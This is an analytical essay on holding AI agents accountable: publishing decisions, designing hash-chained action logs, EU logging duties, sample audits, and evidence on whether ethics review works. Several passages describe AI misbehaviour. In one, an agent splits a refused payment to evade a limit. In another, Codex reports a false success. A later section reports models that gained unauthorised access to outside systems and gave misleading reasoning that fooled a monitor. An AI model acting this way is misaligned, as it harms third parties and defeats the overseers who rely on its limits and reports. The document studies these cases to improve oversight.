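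Staff may also resist keeping records because managers could use them to track each reviewer's speed and mistakes. Some will worry about lawsuits and write as little as possible. But Ariel Clatty, a hospital ethicist quoted in *Ethics consult can go undocumented to the detriment of ethics department*, argues that a missing record can expose staff to liability if a case goes to court. It also prevents the ethics service from finding out how well it is doing.

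Publishing everything would be a mistake. Even without names, neighbours could probably identify a landlord with 40 tenants and a stolen bank account. Fraudsters would learn which checks the office makes, and reviewers may stop writing down their doubts if they expect to see them in a newspaper. Existing rules also require only some records to be published. HHS's text does not require boards to publish minutes, but one consent form from each federally supported clinical trial must go on a public website. Under the European Union's amended Act, the AI Office, which enforces parts of it, must publish its findings against companies, including the company's name and any penalty, while respecting confidential information.

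The decisions about agents most worth publishing are those that cover whole kinds of action, because they work like rules and affect people who have no other way to learn of them. The retailer could publish its ruling that goodwill payments depend on the damage and never on the customer's tone, with the reasons and any dissent. The housing office could publish its permanent rule on suspected account takeovers, including that tenants' claims stay open, but leave out how it verifies a new account. Records of single cases should go only to the people they affect, in plain language and without other people's private information. The deputy's text to the tenants would have been more useful with a case number and a telephone number, because it is hard to complain about a decision that nobody can find.

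Sometimes even the person affected shouldn't see the record yet. If the retailer's invoice agent raises a concern about the purchasing manager, telling her at once could let her destroy evidence. Hospitals have a few similar cases, such as when a medical team asks whether it may leave a treatment option unmentioned and a note in the chart would reveal it. Childers and colleagues warn that keeping a second, hidden record can damage trust if patients find out about it. ASBH's draft recommends that an appropriate body, such as the hospital's ethics committee, formally review any consultation that went ahead without informing and involving the patient or the person deciding for them. The retailer could similarly have someone outside the investigation approve the secrecy and set a date to reconsider it. If the suspicion proves wrong, the manager should be able to read what the agent alleged, what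 the reviewer found, and who else knew.

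## The log of what the agent did

The action log is the machine-kept record of what the agent did and when. The deputy at the housing office refused to close 40 tenants' claims and ordered a hold on their payments. Her case record shows what she allowed, but somebody has to read the action log to find out whether the payments system held all 40 payments, or whether the agent closed a claim anyway at 17:58. The retailer also needs a log, to check whether the agent stayed within the 150 goodwill offers a week that the retailer's standing approval allows.

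### What an entry contains

The software that runs the agent's tools should write the log, because every request passes through it. An agent may report that it sent a letter when the email tool returned an error. An entry for one of the retailer's letters might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 48,213, at 14:02:07 on 3 March |
| What started the task | A complaint that arrived by email at 13:58 |
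| Version of the agent | The model's name, its tools and its instructions on that day |
| Information it opened | The order history and two photographs |
| Exact request | Email tool, the customer's address, an offer of £40, the full text |
| Permission | Standing approval 12, offer 87 of 150 this week |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message |
| Reference for the recipient | G-7Q4K, printed at the foot of the letter |

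*When Agents Act Unwatched* lists most of these parts for an action record, and adds any checks on the action and any handover to a person.

The log also needs entries for refused and failed requests. Suppose the software refuses a goodwill payment of £90 because it is over the limit, and the agent then requests £45 for the customer and £45 for her husband at the same address. A log of only successful payments would contain two ordinary payments. If the log also includes the refusal, an auditor can see that the agent got round the limit.

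### Tying an approval to one exact action

An agent can change a request after a reviewer approves it, perhaps for an innocent reason such as a new price. Software can detect the change with a hash, a short value computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good method nobody can in practice find different data with the same hash.

Suppose the housing office's agent asks to pay a hotel £130 for a family whose flat has flooded.

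1. The software writes out the tool, the hotel's bank account, the amount and the dates in a fixed order, and computes a hash from them.
2. The reviewer sees those same details. When she approves them, the software stores the hash with her name and an expiry time.
3. Just before paying, the software computes the hash again from the request it is about to run.
4. If the two hashes match, it pays and marks the approval as used. If they differ, it refuses, logs the attempt and asks the reviewer again.

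If the agent changes £130 to £310, or replaces the hotel's account with another, the hashes differ and the approval is void. Marking the approval as used stops the agent from paying twice.

The check protects only the details that go into the hash. If a request to pay rent contains the words "the landlord" and the software looks up the bank account later, a thief who changes the account on file can redirect the money without changing the hash. The request should therefore contain the account number. For the same reason, the software should hash the contents of an attachment as well as its file name.

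An exact match is also so strict that correcting a comma in a letter voids its approval. That is a small nuisance, but a hotel bill may vary by a few pounds of tax every time. For such bills, the reviewer can approve a range of amounts, and the software checks that the bill falls within it. Neither check can detect that the family has found a relative to stay with and no longer needs the hotel, so approvals for urgent payments should expire within hours.

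### Chaining entries so that changes show

A log is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. A hash chain makes edits visible. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash, so a change to one entry affects every later hash.

Real systems often use a method called SHA-256, whose hashes are usually written as 64 characters. This example shows the principle with a toy method, which multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the offer in pounds, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 1.

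| Entry | Offer | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40 | 1 × 31 + 40 = 71 | 71 |
| 2 | £10 | 71 × 31 + 10 = 2,211 | 217 |
| 3 | £55 | 217 × 31 + 55 = 6,782 | 800 |

Suppose a complaints manager changes the £10 offer to a polite customer to £60 to hide it. An auditor recalculates the second hash and gets 267, but the log has 217. If the manager replaces 217 with 267, the third hash should be 356, but the log has 800. If the manager also replaces 800 with 356, the whole chain is consistent again, and nobody can detect the change from the log alone.

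Somebody outside the manager's control therefore needs a copy of the latest hash. The retailer could send it to its accountants every evening. They would receive one number and no customer data. If they hold 800 but the log now ends in 356, somebody has altered the log. The toy method is also weak because offers of £10 and £1,007 both give 217 in the second row. SHA-256 is designed to make such a match practically impossible to find.

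A chain can show that nobody has changed the entries since the accountants received the hash, but not that the entries were true when the software wrote them. It also can't reveal an entry that the software never made, because the entries on either side link up without it. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant to turn off blocking also turned off logging.

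One remedy is to have the software log that it is about to send the letter, and send it only if the entry is safely stored. Another is to compare the log with a count that someone else keeps. If the mail provider charges for 9,412 letters and the log contains 9,400, the retailer knows to look for twelve that weren't logged.

Chains can make it awkward to delete personal information, because removing an entry breaks the link to the next one. The usual solution is to store the letters separately and chain only their hashes. The retailer can then delete a letter and still check the rest of the chain. But if the deleted text was short, such as "£10", someone could recover it by hashing every amount from £10 to £60 until one matched. To prevent this, the retailer can add a long random number to each text before hashing it, and delete that number along with the original text.

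### Logging duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires any system that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, and monitor how it works in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match.

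Article 19 requires providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) and Article 26(6) requires deployers (the organisations that use it) to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment of July 2026 postponed the part of the Act that contains all three articles. The new date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of these uses. Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products. The housing office's agent would probably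 fall under Annex III if it decides on public benefits, but the retailer's complaints agent probably would not.

Six months is a short minimum for keeping logs. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered a serious incident that had happened in January. A company that deleted its logs after exactly six months would by then have lost the records it needed to discover such an incident.

### Finding the entries that matter

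An agent that works for hours can leave thousands of log entries, and even a complete log is little use if nobody notices the important one. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models find that entry. One test uses 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to a decision by the agent. In an illustrative case, the agent's cleanup would delete saved data that the user wanted to keep. The monitoring model read each session up to the objection, then had to identify the decision the user most needed to check and cite one or two entries as evidence.

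With the raw log, the eight models cited at least one correct entry in 34% to 55% of sessions. Longer logs were harder, and for three of the models the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Sun and colleagues then used ordinary software to group the entries by task, so that each request appeared with the agent's actions and their results. This raised the scores to between 37% and 61%. The gain is modest, but the grouping takes little compute because it needs no language model.

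False alarms remain a problem. In a further test, only half the sessions contained a decision worth raising. With grouped logs, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with such a decision but also 84% of those without one, so its warnings did little to distinguish the two groups. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, respectively. At those rates, if 20 sessions in 1,000 needed attention, GLM-5.3 would flag about 11 of them and about 157 others.

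The researchers examined where three of the models went wrong with grouped logs. Each model failed on more than half of the 100 sessions, and in every failure it had been given the relevant entries but misjudged them. An organisation that responds to a missed wrong by logging more may therefore not be fixing the cause.

Sun and colleagues also built reviews into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The first review, before Codex carries out a plan, looks for important choices that the plan leaves open. If a tool fails or the plan changes significantly, a second review takes place before Codex reports back. A third checks the conclusions after Codex has carried out a plan, made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes. The researchers ran each of five tasks once with these reviews and once without. In one task, Codex had to check a live connection to an outside service, and all four checks passed.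 Codex reported success when it ran without the reviews, but with them it looked further and found that the checks had used a stored response and that it had made no live request.

Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks when the reviews were included and in none when they weren't. Five pairs of runs are too few to show how often this would happen, and Codex was reviewing its own work. But the triggers would suit other agents. A tool failure is a good moment to look at the log, because an agent that can't do something the usual way may find another way that nobody approved.

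### Auditing by sample

Nobody at the retailer can read every entry, but an auditor can estimate an upper limit on the fault rate by reading a random sample. If a share *p* of all actions is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen actions are all fine is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So an auditor who reads *n* random actions and finds no fault can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

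For *n* = 3,000, the limit is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. Reading 3,000 letters at two minutes each takes 100 hours. If the agent sends 100,000 letters a year, up to about 100 of them could still be faulty. A single fault in the sample would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly one in 630.

The calculation holds only if the auditor recognises every fault she reads. If she notices only 80% of them, 3,000 letters count as 2,400, and the limit becomes one in 800. To find the unfair £10 offers, she also has to compare letters about similar damage.

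The choice of letters also has to be random, and software should make it after the agent has sent them, so that neither the agent nor the staff can know which ones somebody will read. Rare and serious actions need separate treatment because a random sample can miss them. If 12 of the 100,000 letters went to the police, a random sample of 3,000 has a 69% chance of containing none of them, so the auditor should read all 12.

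### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

The largest published audit of agents' logs is Anthropic's 2026 audit of itself. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Two days later, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching transcripts of its own security tests. A transcript is a detailed log that includes the model's written reasoning. In the tests' instructions, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open.

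The company reviewed 141,006 runs. By the next day, it had found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. The company managed to contact two of the three, and neither had noticed the access, so without the transcripts perhaps nobody would have found out.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before this, the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. A random sample of 3,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 12% chance of including at least one of the six.

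The first search was also incomplete. In August, while preparing transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found a set it had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which covered roughly 481 million transcripts from security tests, many other tests and training. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then read those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

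Finding all four incidents again is a useful but weak check on the search, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and because Anthropic designed the search after seeing those four. The company has since reported milder cases, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which it found ten weeks late.

The transcripts also misled the people who read them. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, the company withdrew this explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its further tests suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the incident that most worried the company,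 because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

This is a problem for proposals that rely on an agent's reasoning as the audit record. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, compare a log of that reasoning to a person's memory of why they acted. They want agents to write down which rules they consulted before each important action. That record could help a reviewer work out what to ask, but an auditor should look at the actions and results before reading the reasoning.

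People also have to act on what a search finds. Anthropic reports that its staff wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company has a duty to report an incident only once it knows about it, and that finding out is expensive. A company that never searches therefore has nothing to report. Organisations should fix their audit dates in advance, so that nobody can put one off because the results might be awkward. Anthropic, to its credit, searched before anyone had complained. In an initial scan of its own tests, METR (2026) found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

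### Who can question the organisation

*When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that a log is only evidence, and that accountability also needs someone who can question the organisation, judge its answer and require a correction. Without that, a retailer could have a perfect log and go on underpaying polite customers. The paper's audit of 63 public documents found only one clear description of a way to challenge an action. Clear descriptions of other safeguards were also rare: only six documents clearly placed a stopping point before an action with consequences, four clearly described a checker independent of the agent, and two clearly described how to repair the effects. Many more mentioned these safeguards vaguely. One person did the main coding, and the figures describe only what outsiders can see.

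The argument seems right, and Anthropic's agreement with METR is an example of what is needed beyond the log. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who have permission to share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers have since received the same access to internal systems as staff for safety reviews. METR can therefore question people, but it cannot order a correction. The retailer could let the outside member of its review panel choose log entries, question the people responsible and bring a case back to the panel, which can refuse a whole kind of action.

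Logging everything would make some of this easier, but *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that rich logs can expose customers' messages, passwords and employees' activities to people who don't need to see them. If a clerk asks the office agent to move a meeting because of a hospital appointment, a log kept for checking goodwill offers will also contain information about her health. Her manager could also use the log to see when she starts work and how often she corrects the agent.

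Separate views of the log for different readers help, as they do with case records. An auditor of goodwill payments, for example, doesn't need the clerks' names. The software should remove passwords before it writes an entry. It should also log every search of the log, with a reason, so that a manager who repeatedly looks up one employee has to explain why.

Nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Anthropic could find the January incident only because it had kept transcripts that nobody had a reason to read. But those transcripts came from tests, whereas the retailer's log is full of customers' addresses and family troubles. The paper suggests setting retention periods by kind of action and preserving the relevant entries when a dispute begins. The retailer might keep thank-you notes for six months and accusations for three years, and suspend deletion of any entry that someone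 has complained about.

People affected by an agent's action need to be able to identify its log entry so that their complaint reaches the right one. A customer can quote the reference at the foot of her letter, but some affected people never receive a letter. If a retailer's agent tells a courier firm that a driver stole a parcel, the driver may hear of it only when his shifts stop, and he has no reference to quote. The retailer should either notify him when it makes the claim or let him find the entry with a parcel number and a date.

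## Whether review improves decisions

A driver who finds the log entry about himself can ask the retailer to reconsider its accusation, but this helps him only if reviewers decide better than the agent would alone. Nobody seems to have published a test of this for agents' actions, so the nearest evidence comes from research ethics boards, hospital ethics services and boards that approve changes to computer systems. Researchers in these fields have measured the burdens of review far more often than its benefits.

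### One study before many research boards

When a study runs at several hospitals, each hospital's board may judge the same plan, so researchers can compare the boards. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) sought approval for a low-risk observational study at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and designed it to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, one exempted it from review although it didn't qualify for exemption, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286, and the research staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process.

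About three quarters of the sites made the researchers resubmit at least once, mostly to change the wording of the consent form. Only 12% wanted any change to the study's substance or procedures. Twelve sites asked for provisions that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

Other studies found shorter waits. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) followed an observational study of brain injury through 66 centres in 18 countries. The median time to approval was 114 days, with a range from one day at centres in Serbia and Romania to 535 days at a British centre. No board rejected the study. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013), boards took 14 days on average to approve a quality-improvement study, but local researchers had taken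 45 days to apply, so applicants cause some of the delay that people blame on boards.

England's Health Research Authority tests its research ethics committees by sending many of them the same real application, which has already been decided. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two of these exercises. Fifteen committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion, which means they wanted changes or answers before deciding, and six gave an unfavourable one. Twenty committees considered a study of boxes that let babies sleep safely beside their parents, and they split 15 to 5.

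The committees' reasons varied even more. They raised 130 different points about the herbal trial, and only eight of those came up in more than half of the committees. It was often unclear from the minutes why a committee had refused when others with similar worries had asked for changes.

The committees could not question the researchers in either exercise, which may explain part of the disagreement. But Trace and Kolstoe also looked at a case in which the researchers did answer the committees' concerns. The research team submitted a trial with premature babies to 12 committees, without telling them that the submission was a test. Nine eventually approved the trial. The other three refused because the trial would enrol babies unless their parents opted out, which these committees considered invalid consent.

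Long waits are less of a concern for agents, since the retailer's reviewer needs only fifteen minutes for a letter. Disagreement between reviewers is probably still a problem. Committees of up to 18 people couldn't agree on a herbal trial even with a shared template, so two reviewers at a furniture shop will sometimes disagree about a courier. An agent can also exploit disagreement faster than a scientist can, by rewording a refused letter and resubmitting it until a lenient reviewer is on duty. The software should therefore show every reviewer any earlier refusal of a similar request.

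### Whether research boards protect people

The United States began to require review boards for research after the Tuskegee scandal. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed African American men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them their diagnosis, and did not offer them penicillin when it became available. Sahoo and colleagues argue that boards have "demonstrably" reduced such harms. Studies like Tuskegee are much rarer now, but medical training, the law and public attitudes changed over the same decades and may also explain the decline. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out that a proper comparison would be very difficult, because it would expose some people to the risks of unreviewed research.

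The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that the two agencies overseeing about 2,300 boards had never assessed how well the reviews protect people. The agencies hadn't decided how to do it, and no validated measures existed. They inspect boards only to check whether they follow the rules. One agency aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the other averaged 133.

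GAO recommended that the agencies bring experts together to examine possible measures and adopt suitable ones. It later closed the recommendation as implemented because the experts had met, although the agencies had adopted no new measures.

Direct observation of boards is not very reassuring. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews, but half of the reviews included no comparison of risks and benefits. When a study carried more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not cover ways to reduce it. Some members may have stayed silent because they saw no problem. In another study, *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research*, nine sites exchanged more than 15,000 pages, but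 the essential procedures never changed substantially. That study was already low-risk, so the boards had little to improve.

Boards may still do most of their good before anyone submits a plan, because researchers don't propose what they expect a board to refuse. The retailer's staff might also stop asking agents for aggressive letters once they know someone will read some of the letters. Review won't deter an agent in this way unless someone puts the reviewers' rulings into its instructions or training.

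### The trial of hospital ethics consultation

Hospital ethics consultation has better evidence, because researchers have assigned patients to it at random. Schneiderman and colleagues (2003) studied 551 intensive care patients at seven US hospitals. In each case, the people involved disagreed, or seemed about to, over a question of values, such as whether to continue aggressive treatment. The researchers offered an ethics consultation in 278 cases and left the other 273 to usual care.

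About the same share of patients died in both groups. Among those who died in hospital, the consultation group had less treatment first. Nanavaty, in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, gives the averages:

| | With consultation | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Days in hospital | 8.66 | 11.62 |
| Days in intensive care | 6.42 | 7.86 |
| Days on a ventilator | 6.52 | 8.22 |

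A shorter stay alone does not show that a decision was better, because a consultant could also shorten stays by pressuring families. The death rates and interviews are evidence against that explanation. Staff and families did not feel that the consultant had coerced them, and 87% of those interviewed found the consultation helpful.

Later reviews are more cautious. Cochrane's *Can ethical case interventions improve healthcare?* covers research up to September 2018 and found only four randomised trials, with 1,165 patients. It rated the certainty of the evidence as very low and concluded that nobody can yet determine whether consultation works. In one trial, 74.8% of patients or their representatives were satisfied with care when they had a consultation, compared with 83.6% without one, but that difference could be due to chance. Relias Media's *Ethicists have more evidence that consults are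 effective but outcomes inconsistent* describes a review by Au and colleagues that found high satisfaction and more consensus, but no agreement among researchers about what to measure.

More recent evidence is inconclusive. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients*, studied a Taiwanese hospital that requires a consultation before doctors withdraw life support. Among neurological patients, the average time from consultation to withdrawal fell from 5.0 days in 2013–2014 to 2.6 days in 2018–2020. All 1,150 patients in the study had a consultation, so the change could also reflect growing experience or new attitudes to end-of-life care.

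The trial's findings apply only partly to agents. The consultant got people who already knew they disagreed to talk to each other, whereas the polite customer doesn't know there is anything to discuss. Consultation also takes hours, so the retailer could use it for a few panel cases but not for fifty a week. And shorter stays may save a hospital money, so the trial doesn't show that consultants can persuade an employer to do something expensive, such as raising every polite customer's payment from £10 to £60.

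### Change boards and the DORA surveys

Software changes resemble agents' actions more closely than medical research does. They are numerous and happen quickly, and the people who approve them usually have the same employer as the people who propose them. The main evidence comes from DORA, a software delivery research programme that Google acquired in 2018. Its *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of surveys of more than 31,000 professionals.

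DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by a change advisory board or a senior manager outside the team makes software delivery worse. The earlier book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, found that teams that needed outside approval released changes less often, took longer over them and recovered from failures more slowly. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. The book concludes that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

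That conclusion is too strong for a survey. Companies with fragile systems have more reason to set up a board, which could hide a real benefit. Suppose 20% of changes to fragile systems fail without a board and 15% fail with one, while 15% of changes to sturdy systems fail without one. If only the companies with fragile systems have boards, both groups report 15%. The survey would show no correlation, although each board prevents a quarter of the failures. A company may also create a board because it had a bad outage. The same person often reports both the approval process and the results, so someone who resents the board may judge both harshly.

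The surveys suggest that approval could backfire. In a passage that the software company Redgate quotes, the 2019 report found support for the idea that more approvals lead teams to release larger batches less often, and that larger batches do more damage when they fail. The same could happen with agents. A manager who waits two days for each ruling may ask for one approval that covers twelve kinds of letter, and the reviewer will give each kind less thought.

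However, the surveys measured whether the software kept working. The £10 letter succeeds by that standard, because the email arrives and the complaint closes. So the surveys are a good warning about delay, but they don't show whether reviewers can recognise unfairness.

### Company ethics bodies that fell apart

Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the people who pay them. In 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to meet four times a year. Employees petitioned to remove two members, another resigned in protest, and Google closed the council a week after announcing it.

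Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an ethics board that lasted longer. Its 11 members held two official meetings a year and published two annual reports. In 2022, after three years, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board. Nine members resigned. Axon later set up a new council to give feedback on a limited number of products.

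Google's council failed because of who was on it. Axon's board seems to have worked until the company bypassed it, after which its members could do little except resign publicly. Schuett and colleagues discuss both cases and set out five choices in designing such a board: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources.

Several of their suggestions concern the board's independence. A separate committee could choose the first members, because a bad first choice can make the whole board fail. The company should be able to remove members only for serious reasons, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for how they decided a case. It should fund the board indirectly, as Meta does by funding its Oversight Board through a trust several years in advance. Board members should also gather some information themselves, because managers can delay documents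 or hide the important part in a long one.

The retailer's review panel has only one outside member, but much of this applies to her. With a fixed three-year term and fees paid a year ahead, she could reject a profitable kind of letter without losing that month's income.

Being external does not by itself make a reviewer independent. In the United States, commercial research boards, which are not part of the institutions they serve, reviewed 25% of investigational drug research in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to GAO. Private equity firms have invested in some of these boards, and Senator Warren's office (2023) argued that such takeovers worsen conflicts of interest. A commercial board's income comes from clients who can go elsewhere, so an employee with a secure job may find it easier to refuse approval than an outside consultant who hopes for another contract.

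### Binding power or advice

The argument for giving reviewers binding power is that organisations ignore advice when following it would mean giving something up. Axon's board could not stop the drones, and the Zurich committee could not make its recommendations a condition of the Reddit experiment. Sahoo and colleagues add that an ethics process without a veto can make matters worse through "laundering", in which people treat the record of a careful discussion as if it had fulfilled their responsibility, and then do what they had planned. They also propose protecting reviewers from retaliation and giving the veto to the communities most exposed to the harm, whom companies usually only consult.

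They support this with a small mathematical model. If *n* people share responsibility for a decision, each holds 1/*n* of it, and each of the others cooperates with probability *α*. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then

> *α*<sup>*n*−1</sup> / *n*

With six people and *α* = 0.95, the share is about 13%. With a veto, the model sets it to 100%. The formula neatly describes how responsibility gets lost in a long chain of people, but the model assumes that a veto helps, so it can't count as evidence that one does. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile interests could capture a body with a veto, and they call for studies of real veto decisions.

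One argument for having reviewers only advise is that they make mistakes. At two of the sites in Green and colleagues' study, reviewers required changes that put participants at more risk. Some committees would have refused the herbal medicine trial outright, while others would not have. People may also be more open with an adviser than with someone who can stop their project, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a board that can overrule them. The best trial evidence for any of these institutions comes from hospital consultants, who only advise.

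But those consultants advise doctors, who have a professional duty to the patient, and the family is usually in the room. A complaints manager has no comparable duty to a courier and may never speak to him. Advice is less likely to be enough when the person receiving it benefits from ignoring it and never meets the person harmed as a result.

Refusing a letter also does much less harm than refusing a study, so reviewers' refusals should normally be binding, with a quick appeal for cases such as the bunk-bed warning, where a wrong refusal could lead to an injury. Software makes refusals easier to enforce. The email tool will not send a letter that the reviewer refused, whereas a board that oversees a company by contract can at most claim damages afterwards. A determined manager can still type the letter and send it by hand, so somebody should check for that.

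### The objection that review protects the organisation

A critic could accept all of this and still say that ethical review mainly serves the organisation that pays for it. The retailer chooses the reviewers, writes the triggers and keeps the records. If a newspaper finds the £10 letters, the retailer can answer that its ethics panel approved them. Some writers call this "ethics washing". The effort research boards spend on consent forms gives the charge some support, because the forms help an institution defend itself in court as well as inform participants.

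The organisation's interests often overlap with other people's. A retailer that fears a lawsuit from the courier will check the photographs more carefully, which benefits the courier whatever the retailer's motive. The objection is strongest where those interests diverge, as with the polite customer, who will never find out and so won't sue.

Outsiders can check whether a company's review ever goes against the company, though they can't check its motives. Published refusals are one sign that it does, although Microsoft's figures for sensitive cases don't include them. A company could pad the count with proposals that nobody seriously wanted, so it should describe what it gave up with each important refusal. Outside members can provide another sign, if the company publishes how often they attended, how often they disagreed and why any of them left. The public learned more about Axon from the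 resignations of nine outside members than it could have from Axon's annual reports.

The appeal route is the easiest part of a review process to test. A consumer group could help twenty customers complain about an agent's letter, then count how many got an answer from a person, how long it took and how many decisions changed. This would expose a review process that exists only on paper. It would not show whether a panel's decisions were right, because even a sincere panel can share its company's view of what customers deserve.

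### Measures of a review process

GAO suggested several ways to test research boards, including mock applications, audits by other boards, and surveys of members, researchers and participants. The retailer could adapt these methods for its own review process. The table lists five measures, each of which can mislead.

| Measure | How the retailer could count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
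| Decisions changed | Share of cases in which reviewers refused the action or altered its substance | The altered action may be worse |
| Harms missed | Wrongs that auditors or complaints later reveal in actions that went ahead | Many people never learn that an agent wronged them |
| Time taken | The median wait and the slowest tenth, from proposal to decision | A quick answer may be a careless one |
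| Emergency approvals overturned | Share that the retrospective reviewer would have refused on the facts known at the time | A low share may mean that the reviewer is a friend |
| Agreement | A second reviewer decides one case in ten without seeing the first decision | Both reviewers may make the same mistake |

The first measure should exclude changes of wording, or reviewers can look active by making trivial edits. Somebody who doesn't know which version came first should also judge whether each change was an improvement. The sites that increased the risk in Green and colleagues' study would have received credit under a simple count of changes.

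The rate at which reviewers agree should be compared with the rate expected by chance. If two reviewers each refuse one letter in six at random, they will agree on 72% of letters, because (5/6)² + (1/6)² = 26/36. So 80% agreement is only slightly above chance. The cases they disagree on are the ones to take to the panel, though low agreement doesn't show which reviewer is right.

Small numbers are another problem. If the retailer has 20 emergency approvals in a year and the retrospective reviewer overturns none, the true rate of bad approvals could still be as high as 14%. The retailer should read those 20 cases closely rather than rely on the percentage. It should also not set targets for any of these measures, since a reviewer required to overturn one approval in ten would have a reason to overturn sound ones.

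An agent handles enough similar cases that some can go unreviewed for comparison, which research boards can't easily arrange. Suppose a trigger has stopped 200 goodwill letters, and the software sends a random half to reviewers and lets the other half go out. An outside auditor then grades all 200 final letters without knowing which were reviewed. If one letter in six is wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, the auditor should find about 17 wrong letters in the unreviewed half and about 3 in the reviewed half. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

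This would be an experiment on customers, and it means sending letters the retailer has some reason to doubt. It is defensible only for harms the retailer can fully repair. The panel should approve it first, and every customer the auditor finds underpaid should get the difference. The retailer should not run it on accusations, because a correction can't restore both a courier's lost week of work and his reputation.
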